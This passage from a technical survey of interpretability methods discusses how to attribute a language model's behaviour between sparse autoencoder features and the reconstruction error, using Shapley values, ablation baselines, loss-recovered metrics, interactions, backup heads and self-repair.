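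Their example is a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the input's Shapley value is 2. Increasing x would nevertheless lower the output, because it is already at its maximum. In the same way, a large positive Shapley value for a feature does not imply that strengthening the feature will strengthen the behaviour.

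Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, which forces Shapley values to divide interactions equally among the inputs. If a model multiplies d independent inputs that each average zero, knowing only some of them leaves the expected output at zero, so each input gets 1/d of the output, even if one is much larger than the rest. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that describes additivity as "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms.

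One response is to drop symmetry and average over only some of the orders. Frye and colleagues proposed this for inputs with a known causal order, putting causes before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much a researcher claims to know, but Rozenfeld sees the ability to use such knowledge as a strength. For features and error, a researcher might always put the features first, reasoning that the error should get credit only for what the features cannot explain. The features' share then equals the loss recovered.

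In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) address a different complaint, that a large Shapley value has no clear statistical meaning. If a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height get 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, it is unclear which of them a doctor should treat as important. For models that choose between two classes, they prove that an input's Shapley value is an upper bound on the expected p-value of a test of the overall hypothesis that the input makes no difference. This can support a claim that a part matters, but not that it accounts for 22% of a behaviour. Their tests also use conditional distributions, so an input the model doesn't use may still appear to matter if it is correlated with one the model does use.

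The Shapley value gives the same total weight to contributions made to small sets and to large ones. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) shows that this can put inputs in the wrong order of importance. SHAP is a widely used method for computing Shapley values for single predictions. In one of the paper's settings, f = 1.5x₁ + x₂ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.6. When x₁ = −0.6 and x₂ = 1, the output is 0.1. The prediction from x₁ alone is −1.26, and the prediction from x₂ alone is 1.9, which is further from the true output. Yet the conditional Shapley values are −1.53 for x₁ and 1.63 for x₂, so x₂ ranks higher by absolute value. As percentages of the output, these are −1,530% and 1,630%, so shares are of little use when large contributions nearly cancel.

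The area in which such mistakes occur grew with the correlation. As a remedy, Kwon and Zou learn the weights from data. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.6, they added the inputs from most to least important and summed the remaining prediction error at each step. The learned weights gave 0.77, compared with 1.65 for the Shapley value and 1.49 for the effect of adding each input last. However, they chose the weights to minimize this score. The Shapley value had the smallest estimation error of the three, and Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an attribution.

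The learned weights also give up efficiency. With two parts, let the weight be w for the contribution when added first and 1 − w when added last. For the substitutes, the values sum to

(7.5 + 3)w + (5 + 0.5)(1 − w) = 5.5 + 5w

which equals the total of 8 only if w = 1/2. The method may therefore help to rank thousands of features, but it does not provide a better way to divide a behaviour into two shares.

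### Credit for irrelevant inputs

A more radical objection is that the input with the largest Shapley value can be irrelevant to the prediction. An input is irrelevant in this sense if it belongs to no minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, this happens for some yes-or-no function.

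In their example, the output is 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0, and 0 otherwise. When all four inputs are 1, the output is 0. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₄ is, and no other minimal set of inputs does, so x₄ is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 0.17, while the others each get −0.12. If nothing is known about the first three inputs, learning that x₄ = 1 doubles the chance of an output of 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. The average over orders includes this effect, even though it disappears once the other inputs are known to be 1.

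The same thing can happen with an SAE's error. Suppose a model always refuses a certain prompt when the prompt's features are present, whichever error accompanies them. With features from other prompts, it refuses 30% of the time if the original error is present and 10% otherwise. The error's Shapley value is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1, out of a total of 0.9, although the error is irrelevant to this refusal by Huang and Marques-Silva's definition.

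Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what a researcher wants to know. The function in the example does use x₄, which decides the output for many other inputs. Defenders can therefore reply that the dummy axiom doesn't apply, because it guarantees zero only for a part that never changes v. The logical definition concerns what guarantees one output, whereas the Shapley value measures average changes, including changes from starting points where other parts are missing. It is also unclear how common the problem is. For the basic case of an irrelevant input with a nonzero Shapley value, the number of functions proven to have the problem is only about the square root of the number of all yes-or-no functions, though this bound is described as loose. When splitting behaviour between features and error, a researcher can tell whether the error matters to the intact model on this prompt from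 its effect when removed last, but not from its Shapley value.

### A test on SAE features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared Shapley values for SAE features with the effects of changing those features. They used film-review sentences, GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 features for layer 7. They trained two probes, a linear one and a small neural network that used 116 of the features, to predict from the feature strengths whether a sentence was positive or negative. They divided each probe's output among the features with SHAP and with two gradient-based methods.

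For the neural probe, the three methods' rankings of the 116 features agreed moderately to strongly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. To test the rankings, Xie and Al-Moubayed strengthened one feature at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The size of a feature's SHAP value correlated only weakly with the size of this change, at 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. The sign of the SHAP value did not predict the direction of the change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16 that could be due to chance. The linear probe's raw weights predicted the direction better, at 0.41. When Xie and Al-Moubayed instead used ten random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

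Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences that differ by a short added clause containing a sentiment word, and 100 pairs that differ by the deletion of the only sentiment word. They checked whether the attributions ranked features whose strength had changed above randomly chosen ones. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's word preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, each by too little to detect.

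These results show that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they have found causes. They are less informative about the Shapley formula itself. The SHAP values for the linear probe were exact, so approximation error cannot explain why they matched the interventions only weakly. A likelier reason is that SHAP divided a probe's output among the features, while the interventions changed the output of GPT-2, which might not use the same features. The attributions also covered only one token position, and the study tested only one small model, layer and task.

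The study gives no share for the error term, e. Its probes take only feature strengths as input, so none of their output can be attributed to e. Its interventions don't measure the effect of e either, because their baseline is the unedited reconstruction, which omits e. A Shapley split between features and error would use GPT-2's word preference as the readout. The baseline run already gives the value with only the features, and an ordinary run of GPT-2 gives the value with both. The study lacks a run with only the error and a run with neither.

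## Ablation: removing features or error and measuring the change

A full set of four runs requires removing ĥ, e or both from the activation. The later layers still need a complete vector as input, so a researcher has to replace whatever is removed. The change in the readout then depends on both what was removed and what replaced it.

### Choosing a replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of replacing a component's value. Later layers lose information about the input that they would have used, which the paper calls deletion, and they also receive new information from the replacement, which it calls spoofing. Spoofing may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or the replacement may conflict with the rest of the activation and put later layers in a state that never arose during training. Li and Janson argue that only deletion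 shows how much the model relied on the component.

Suppose a component is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, the model's output equals the component, and we measure the effect of ablation by the squared change in the output.

| Replacement | Value used | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Resampled | 1 or 3 at random | 2 |
| Best constant | 2 | 1 |

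All the replacements in the table remove the same information about which kind of input the model is processing. Replacing the component with zero does the most damage because its value is never near 0. Resampling uses only values that really occur, but half the time it gives the later layers the wrong value for the input.

Replacing a component with its mean can do worse than resampling it when the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a component is 1 or −1 equally often and the later layers square it. The output is always 1, so the sign has no effect. Replacing the component with its mean of 0 changes every output to 0, while resampling it changes none of them.

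Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model, on average over a task. They approximate this constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and none of them does less damage than the best one. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation is therefore due to spoofing.

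"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP sublayers of GPT-2 Small, using sentences about who gave something to whom. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers. The proportions may differ for SAE features and errors.

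Both the mean and the best constant depend on the inputs used to calculate them. For example, if a feature is active when a model refuses, its mean over harmful prompts is about as strong as its activation during a refusal, so replacing it with that mean may change nothing. Its mean over harmless prompts is close to zero, so using that mean instead removes the refusal signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most model components, and repeats its main experiments with means from corrupted versions of the task's inputs.

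Zero ablation and mean ablation of an SAE's error e are the same on text like the SAE's training text, because the error averages zero there. The reconstruction run performs both. On prompts that provoke refusals or lies, the average error may not be zero, so the two methods can differ. Resampling replaces e with the error e′ from another prompt. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the squared length of the change e′ − e is on average twice that of e, so resampling moves the activation further than dropping the error does.

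The choice of replacement matters more for the reconstruction. Replacing ĥ with zero gives the later layers only e, which is unlike any activation they normally receive, while replacing ĥ with its mean gives them h̄ + e, which is near the centre of the real activations. Researchers could call either one the error-only run, but the two could give very different values of v(E). Optimal ablation adds another problem because all four runs must use the same constant to replace e, and the best constant when the features are present may not be the best when they are absent.

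Zero is a more natural replacement for a single feature, because most features are inactive on most tokens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines zero ablation and mean ablation as edits that leave the error e in place. Zero ablation subtracts fᵢdᵢ from h, and mean ablation adds (f̄ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ, where f̄ᵢ is the feature's reference mean. A feature with a strength of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.05. Mean ablation therefore does almost the same as zero ablation where the feature is active, but it also adds 0.05dᵢ on the other 99% of tokens.

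When features are ablated by resampling, the ones that rank as most important can depend on how the resampling is done. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested two versions. The first replaced a feature's strength at every token with a random draw from all its strengths, most of which are zero. The second resampled only at tokens where the feature was active, and drew only nonzero strengths. In GPT-2, 4% of the 50 features ranked highest by the first version had a match in an SAE trained with a different seed, compared with 83% for the second. The second version did less well in Pythia-1.4B, where only 27.5% of its top features had a match.

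### Removing the error and removing features

In the reconstruction run, the later layers receive ĥ, and the readout is v(F). If a researcher instead removes all the features and keeps the error, the readout is v(E). These are two of the four values, and the intact run gives another, v(FE).

Besides these three values, a researcher needs the run that lacks both parts to calculate each part's effect as a fraction of the total and to tell whether the parts interact. In the earlier substitutes example, that run had a loss of 11, and the interaction was −2.5. If its loss had been 8.5 and the other three losses the same, the interaction would have been zero.

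Researchers rarely remove all the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed small sets of features to study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They used three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each of four tasks, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and in nearly all prompt templates. They set those features to zero at the last token of the prompt, decoded the result, added the original error back and ran the later layers.

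As a control, they removed 20 random sets of features, each the same size as the selected set and similar in how often and how strongly its features activated. The results for the TopK SAE were as follows.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without selected features | Average accuracy without random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
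| Find a trigger and give its label | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule with invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The intact accuracy is 100% because Hoang and colleagues tested only examples that the model had answered correctly. The random sets rule out the explanation that removing any nine equally active features would do the same damage. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did on average. With one design, however, the drop on the copying task was only 4.3 percentage points.

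These results don't show how much of the behaviour the error carries. Testing every combination of the selected features, the other features and the error would take eight runs, and the table compares only the intact run with the run that lacks the selected features. In the trigger task, accuracy fell to 18.4% without the nine selected features, so the other features and the error together seldom produced the right answer. If removing the error had also lowered accuracy to 18.4%, the error would have been just as necessary as those nine features.

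To measure how single features change the logits, the same study compares the reconstruction with and without a feature, leaving the error e out of both runs. The first design measures a feature's effect with e present. Applying both designs to the same feature and readout would give the interaction between that feature and the error. The study's results cannot be combined in this way because it measures accuracy in the first design and changes in logits in the second.

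Ablating a feature can also have no effect even when the model uses that feature's direction. In a toy model, Bal found dictionary features whose directions matched a true feature almost perfectly but which were never active when that true feature was present. Removing them did nothing because their strength was already zero, but in some cases adding the same direction to the activation changed the output as expected. The true feature's part of the activation must then have been in other dictionary features or in the error, which the ablation didn't remove. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, which makes the component look less important than it is.

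The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a statistical measure of association ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as long. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, which point the same way. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of a single feature's nonzero ablation effect in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for linear probes. The probes use only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature active only on earlier tokens.

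Readouts such as accuracy can also hide the effects of an ablation. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), GPT-2 Small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task and 99.5% on a copying task. No ablation can lower a score of zero, and near 100% an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Comparing the two tasks could therefore make a component look specific to copying when it is not. The study recommends a continuous readout and matched controls on data not used to select the components. Hoang and colleagues used matched controls, but accuracy may understate the damage from ablating their random sets.

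### Loss recovered

The most common measure of an SAE's effect on the model's output is loss recovered,

(L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

where L_SAE is the loss in the reconstruction run. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, calculates L_ablated by replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction is as good as the original activation, and a score of 0 means that it is no better than zeros.

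This ablation removes the whole residual stream at that layer, so the resulting loss is very high. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 10/11, or 91%. But a rise in loss from 2 to 3 is large. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 2.7. With a milder ablation that gave a loss of 4, the same SAE would score only 50%.

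The losses Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B show the same problem. The reconstruction nearly halved the average probability of the correct token under their smoothed predictions, but loss recovered would still be 92% if the baseline were a uniform guess.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes measuring how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the reconstruction run. When an SAE with 16 million features was inserted into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

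Converting an increase in loss into an equivalent reduction in training compute requires a scaling curve, which relates the loss of similar models to their compute. Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in compute. A reconstruction that raises the loss from 2 to 3 would then make the model equivalent to one trained with a hundredth of the compute, even though the reconstruction's loss recovered might be 91%. Small increases in loss matter more on this scale because a well-trained model needs much more compute for each further improvement.

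The compute measure requires a suitable scaling curve, which researchers outside the company that trained the model often lack. It also matches models by loss, but a large model running on a reconstruction may fail on different tasks from a smaller model with the same loss. For GPT-4, neither 98.2% nor 10% is the share of behaviour that the features carry, because neither figure measures what the error can do alone.

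Any measure based on loss also ignores part of the output, because loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token. A reconstruction could leave that probability unchanged and rearrange all the others. KL divergence compares the whole output. If p is the intact model's probability for each possible token and q is the probability after an intervention, it is

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

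### Comparing the error with random changes

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether the error's length could explain the damage from dropping it. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised loss and KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. This seemed to show that SAEs systematically miss things the model needs.

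The random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the later layers of GPT-2 Small respond mainly to 50 of the 768 dimensions, a random change has on average only 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length in those 50. An SAE's error comes from real activations, so it may have a far larger share of its squared length in them.

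In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) moved a real activation towards other real activations and, as a baseline, towards random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The output changed after a shorter distance when the target was real. They did not test SAE errors, so their experiment is relevant to Gurnee's result only for its choice of baseline.

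Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that baseline. Moving from an activation h towards a target x means adding a multiple of x − h, which partly subtracts the original activation, and this subtraction does a lot of damage by itself. They instead added the difference between two other activations, so the direction did not depend on h. Real and covariance-matched activations then gave almost the same results. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its finding about real directions.

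Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison on about two million tokens. They confirmed that reconstructions did much more damage than changes in random directions. But changes of the same length along the difference between two activations usually raised the KL divergence by closer to the amount that the SAE error did. At layer 6 the two increases were nearly equal. The match varied considerably between layers, so this fairer baseline explains most of the gap at some layers but not necessarily at others.

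The error e can carry information even if removing it does the same damage as adding an unrelated vector u of the same length. For example, damage to a linear readout y = w·h can be measured by the squared change in y. Removing e takes away its contribution w·e to the output, which gives a score of (w·e)², while adding u gives (w·u)². If e and u have components of similar size along w, the average damage is about the same. Equal damage means that the later layers are about as sensitive to the error as to a typical difference between activations, and the error could still carry ordinary features that the dictionary lacks.

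*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) applies a similar test to image classifiers. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a change Δ to the residual stream. The control keeps the original output and adds Δ with its entries shuffled, which has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed. In a small MambaVision model, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and adding the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In another network, DeiT-Small, ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did.

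The control suggests that most of the first model's 0.34 points of damage per block would follow from any equally large change at the same place. However, shuffling the entries ignores the directions in which real activations vary, a weakness it shares with Gurnee's baseline. Kousar and Zia's second control, which keeps each entry's size and flips some signs, supports the same conclusion for MambaVision, but it leaves about half of the entries unchanged.

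An ablation effect therefore combines the loss of information with damage from an off-distribution input. In the reconstruction run, the later layers lose the information e carried about the prompt. They also receive ĥ, which may be shorter than a real activation and lack its usual fine structure. A control of equal length roughly estimates the second effect, but the estimate depends on which directions the researcher treats as typical. Retraining the later layers on ĥ might reduce the second effect, but it would also change the model under study.

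The damage need not grow in proportion to the error's length either. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output rather than the activation. These SAEs have large reconstruction errors but change the output little. When Lee and Heimersheim artificially lengthened the errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average. The original error is long, but it lies in directions where errors up to a certain length have little effect on the later layers.

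### Explaining less variance with a better loss

Two studies from 2026 found SAEs that leave more of the activation unexplained than ordinary ones but produce a lower loss. The first, *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), replaces activations at several layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so much of a later activation is carried over from earlier ones, and separate SAEs have to learn the same structure repeatedly. *ReSAE* instead predicts each later activation from an earlier one with a linear map plus a constant, trains the later SAE only on the part this map misses, and adds the prediction back when reconstructing the activation.

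Poduval and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ReSAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, allowing between 40 and 320 active features per layer. The ordinary SAEs explained 82.3 to 90.2% of the variance, and the ReSAEs explained 78.0 to 86.4%. But when the researchers replaced all four layers with reconstructions of the intact model's activations, the ReSAEs gave a lower loss than the ordinary SAEs at every setting. With 320 active features per layer, the ReSAEs' loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

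That comparison is a weaker test of several layers than it appears. Each replacement overwrites the residual stream, so if the researchers replace every token and each SAE receives clean activations, only the reconstruction at layer 18 should affect the final loss. Poduval and colleagues also ran a harder test in which each SAE received the activations produced by the earlier replacements. In that test, the ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active features per layer, but not with 40 or 80.

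The two kinds of SAE also differ in how many features they use. A ReSAE's reconstruction of layer 18 includes predictions from the features at layers 0, 6 and 12 as well as its own features. Some of the improvement may come from these extra features. Even so, the results show that an SAE that explains more variance can do worse on loss. An error term with a larger variance may contain less of the information that later layers use.

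In the second study, leaving out the error improved prediction. *ScopeSAE* trains one SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, it uses a gradient to select the layer whose activation matters most for predicting the next token, and replaces only that activation with the SAE's reconstruction. With 64 active features, this made the loss 0.20 lower than the intact model's. Loss recovered was 1.03, so the error's share when added last was −3%.

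The selection normally uses the actual next token, which might leak the answer. When the study selected the layer using the model's own most likely token instead, the loss fell by about the same amount (0.206), so the leak doesn't explain the result.

Restoring the component of the error perpendicular to the prediction's gradient raised the loss by 0.330, but restoring the component along the gradient lowered it by 0.111. The two effects sum to a rise of 0.219, close to the rise of about 0.20 from restoring the whole error. The error therefore contains both useful and harmful parts, and a single share of −3% does not show how large they are.

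One possible reason removing the error improved the model's predictions is that the test used ordinary web text, while the model's developers had fine-tuned it to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, its predictions are no longer optimized to minimize loss on web text, so changing its activations can bring that loss back down. Removing the error might not help on the conversations the developers fine-tuned the model for.

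The negative share also depends on measuring the change by loss. By KL divergence, the ScopeSAE reconstruction was more than four times as far from the intact model as a TopK SAE's. When the researchers retrained the decoder to bring the output closer to the intact model's, the KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 on the study's scale, but the loss went from below the intact model's to 0.07 above it.

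The study attributes the larger KL divergence to better predictions. If the goal is to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes, a reconstruction that corrects those mistakes leaves out part of the behaviour. When behaviour is measured by KL divergence from the intact model, adding the error last always brings the divergence to zero, its minimum, so the error's share cannot be negative. The same error can therefore have a negative share of the model's accuracy in predicting text but a positive share of its output.

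## Interactions: when the effects of the parts do not add up

Two parts of an activation are redundant if either is enough to produce a behaviour, and synergistic if the behaviour needs both. The substitutes and complements in the earlier loss examples are partial cases of redundancy and synergy. When the features and the error are purely redundant, they act like the inputs of an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is present. When they are purely synergistic, they act like the inputs of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are present. The table compares the two gates with a simple sum, in which each part contributes half of the output.

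| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one part (either) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with both parts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error's credit, added first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Error's credit, removed from the intact activation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error's Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Removing the error from the intact activation makes the error look irrelevant in the OR case and indispensable in the AND case. Adding the error first gives the opposite impression. The Shapley value is 0.5 in all three columns, so it cannot distinguish the three cases.

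Whether the parts combine like an OR gate or an AND gate depends on the later layers as well as on the parts. Suppose the features and the error each supply a refusal signal of 1, and the later layers produce a refusal when the total exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, either signal is enough, but if it is 1.5, both are necessary, even though the signals themselves are unchanged.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the same three cases to connections between a model's components. They show that removing inputs one at a time from an intact run finds every input of an AND gate but can miss inputs of an OR gate. Restoring inputs one at a time to a corrupted run can instead miss inputs of an AND gate. Combining the two tests separates the cases, because an input that matters only when removed belongs to an AND gate, and one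 that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup routes for one function, while AND gates often linked routes for different functions that the task required.

### Hidden backups

When either of two components can supply the signal that later layers use, deleting just one has no effect. A researcher who removes the error and sees no change in refusals therefore cannot conclude that the error carries no refusal signal.

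In a well-known example from GPT-2 Small, three attention heads, which move information between tokens, help the model produce the right name in sentences about who gave something to whom. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the right name's 2.57-logit lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits. Eight other heads act as backups. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

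Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure the effect of ablating each head twice, with and without the primary heads present, and rank heads by the increase when the primary heads are missing. This ranking placed a backup above a non-backup head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. The probability fell to 0.40 when they replaced the primary heads in this test with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The increase therefore depended on which heads were missing, not only on how badly the model was damaged.

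The same comparison could be useful for SAEs. A researcher could measure each feature's ablation effect with the error present and again with the error removed. If a feature's effect grows, that feature may duplicate something in the error.

### Self-repair

Self-repair is when later layers compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might have explained why a model learns backups.

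Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit directly, not through later components. They compared this with the change in the logit when the head is ablated. If the direct effect is 0.5 and ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and ablation sometimes raised the logit.

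Normalisation possibly accounted for 30% of the repair. Before computing logits, the model divides the final activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the activation, so the division amplifies what remains. Another part of the repair came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely.

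Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one: the compensating units already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation releases that opposition. They tested four models on true and false statements. In each model, they varied the strength of one or two neurons that together accounted for over half of the verdict. For a later unit r, they fitted the line

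contribution of r = own_r + γ_r λ

where λ is 1 at the neurons' natural value and −1 at the value they take for the opposite statement. A unit with a negative γ_r is a counterweight. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so other kinds of compensation may follow different rules. The response also levelled off beyond the natural range.

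The shape of a later unit's response affects how a behaviour is divided between features and error. Suppose the activation supplies a signal of 1 and a later unit always subtracts 40% of it, leaving a readout of 0.6. Removing the signal then lowers the readout by 0.6 instead of 1. The later unit has followed the same rule throughout, though the difference can look like a repair of 0.4. If the features and the error each supply half of the signal, removing either lowers the readout by 0.3 and removing both lowers it by 0.6. The effects add up, so every rule for dividing the behaviour gives each part 50%.

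The effects of removing components in different layers can fail to add up even in this linear example. Removing the later unit alone raises the readout by 0.4, so the separate effects of removing the signal and the unit sum to a fall of 0.2, but removing both lowers the readout by 0.6. The extra damage that Gong and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that the backups switch on only after an ablation. Two parts of the same activation, such as the features and the error, can interact only if the response is nonlinear. For example, the two parts are redundant if a backup fully replaces either one but fails when both are missing.

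In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how models compensate for removed attention heads, using sentences about who gave something to whom. They divided the compensation into three parts: weaker suppression by heads that normally oppose the predicted name, the net response of all other components, and normalisation. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, these parts restored 0.32, 0.51 and about 0.14 logits respectively.

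Repair was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters ended slightly above its original score, while the one with 12 billion still lost about 0.38 logits. In the intact run, suppressing heads lowered the score by about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model's score could recover more when these heads suppressed less.

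The larger model's backups still mattered. In a separate test, the direct loss was 0.85 logits and the other heads' changes added up to a repair of only 0.07, but preventing selected heads from responding increased the damage by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing responses may have partly cancelled each other out. A small total repair can therefore hide substantial compensation. All these figures come from one narrow task, and none separates the effect of an SAE's features from that of its error.

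### What controls the size of an interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a formula for the interaction between a component and the rest of the residual stream. The derivation also works for features and error, because the later layers receive their sum. If the readout is a smooth function of the activation,

I = (ĥ − r_F)ᵀ H̄ (e − r_E)

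r_F and r_E are the replacements for the two parts, as before. H̄ is the matrix of the readout's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the activations in the four runs. Second derivatives measure how much the readout's slope changes between activations, so the interaction is small if the error hardly differs from its replacement or if the readout is nearly linear across the four runs.

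In the earlier example, ĥ = (3, 4) and e = (0.2, 0). With zeros as replacements and h₁ × h₂ as the readout, the four runs give 12.8 with both parts, 12 with only the features, 0 with only the error and 0 with neither. The interaction is 0.8. The formula also gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, the product of the features' second entry and the error's first.

Interactions can be as large as the effects themselves. For one of the three primary heads in GPT-2 Small, restoring its output in a corrupted run raised the correct name's lead by 2.575 logits, while removing it from an intact run lowered the lead by only 0.294. The difference, −2.281, is the interaction. On a grammar task, however, the two measurements ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically (correlation 0.996), because the intact and corrupted prompts differed by only one word and the activations changed little. Removing all of a prompt's features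 is a much larger change, so a researcher cannot assume that the interaction with the error is small.

A part can even help in one context and hurt in another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 Small's 144 heads into the 26 in a published circuit for this task and the 118 outside it. Removing the outside heads lowered the correct name's lead by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was missing. If an SAE's error behaved like this, a single number for its contribution would not show that its effect changes sign.

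Changing components one at a time is poorly suited to finding interactions between them. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, used recorded activations from three models to calculate how visible a possible interaction between two components would be. In 171 of 185 runs, its mean square was over ten times as large when they changed both components together as when they changed one at a time. But a detectable interaction may still be small. When they directly tested one connection between heads in GPT-2 Small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They describe this result as exploratory.

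### Steering instead of ablating

Some researchers avoid the problem of redundancy by adding a feature instead of removing it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character, the characters it plays and the characters in its stories. They steered the model by adding to the activation, at every token,

α × (the feature's peak strength) × dᵢ

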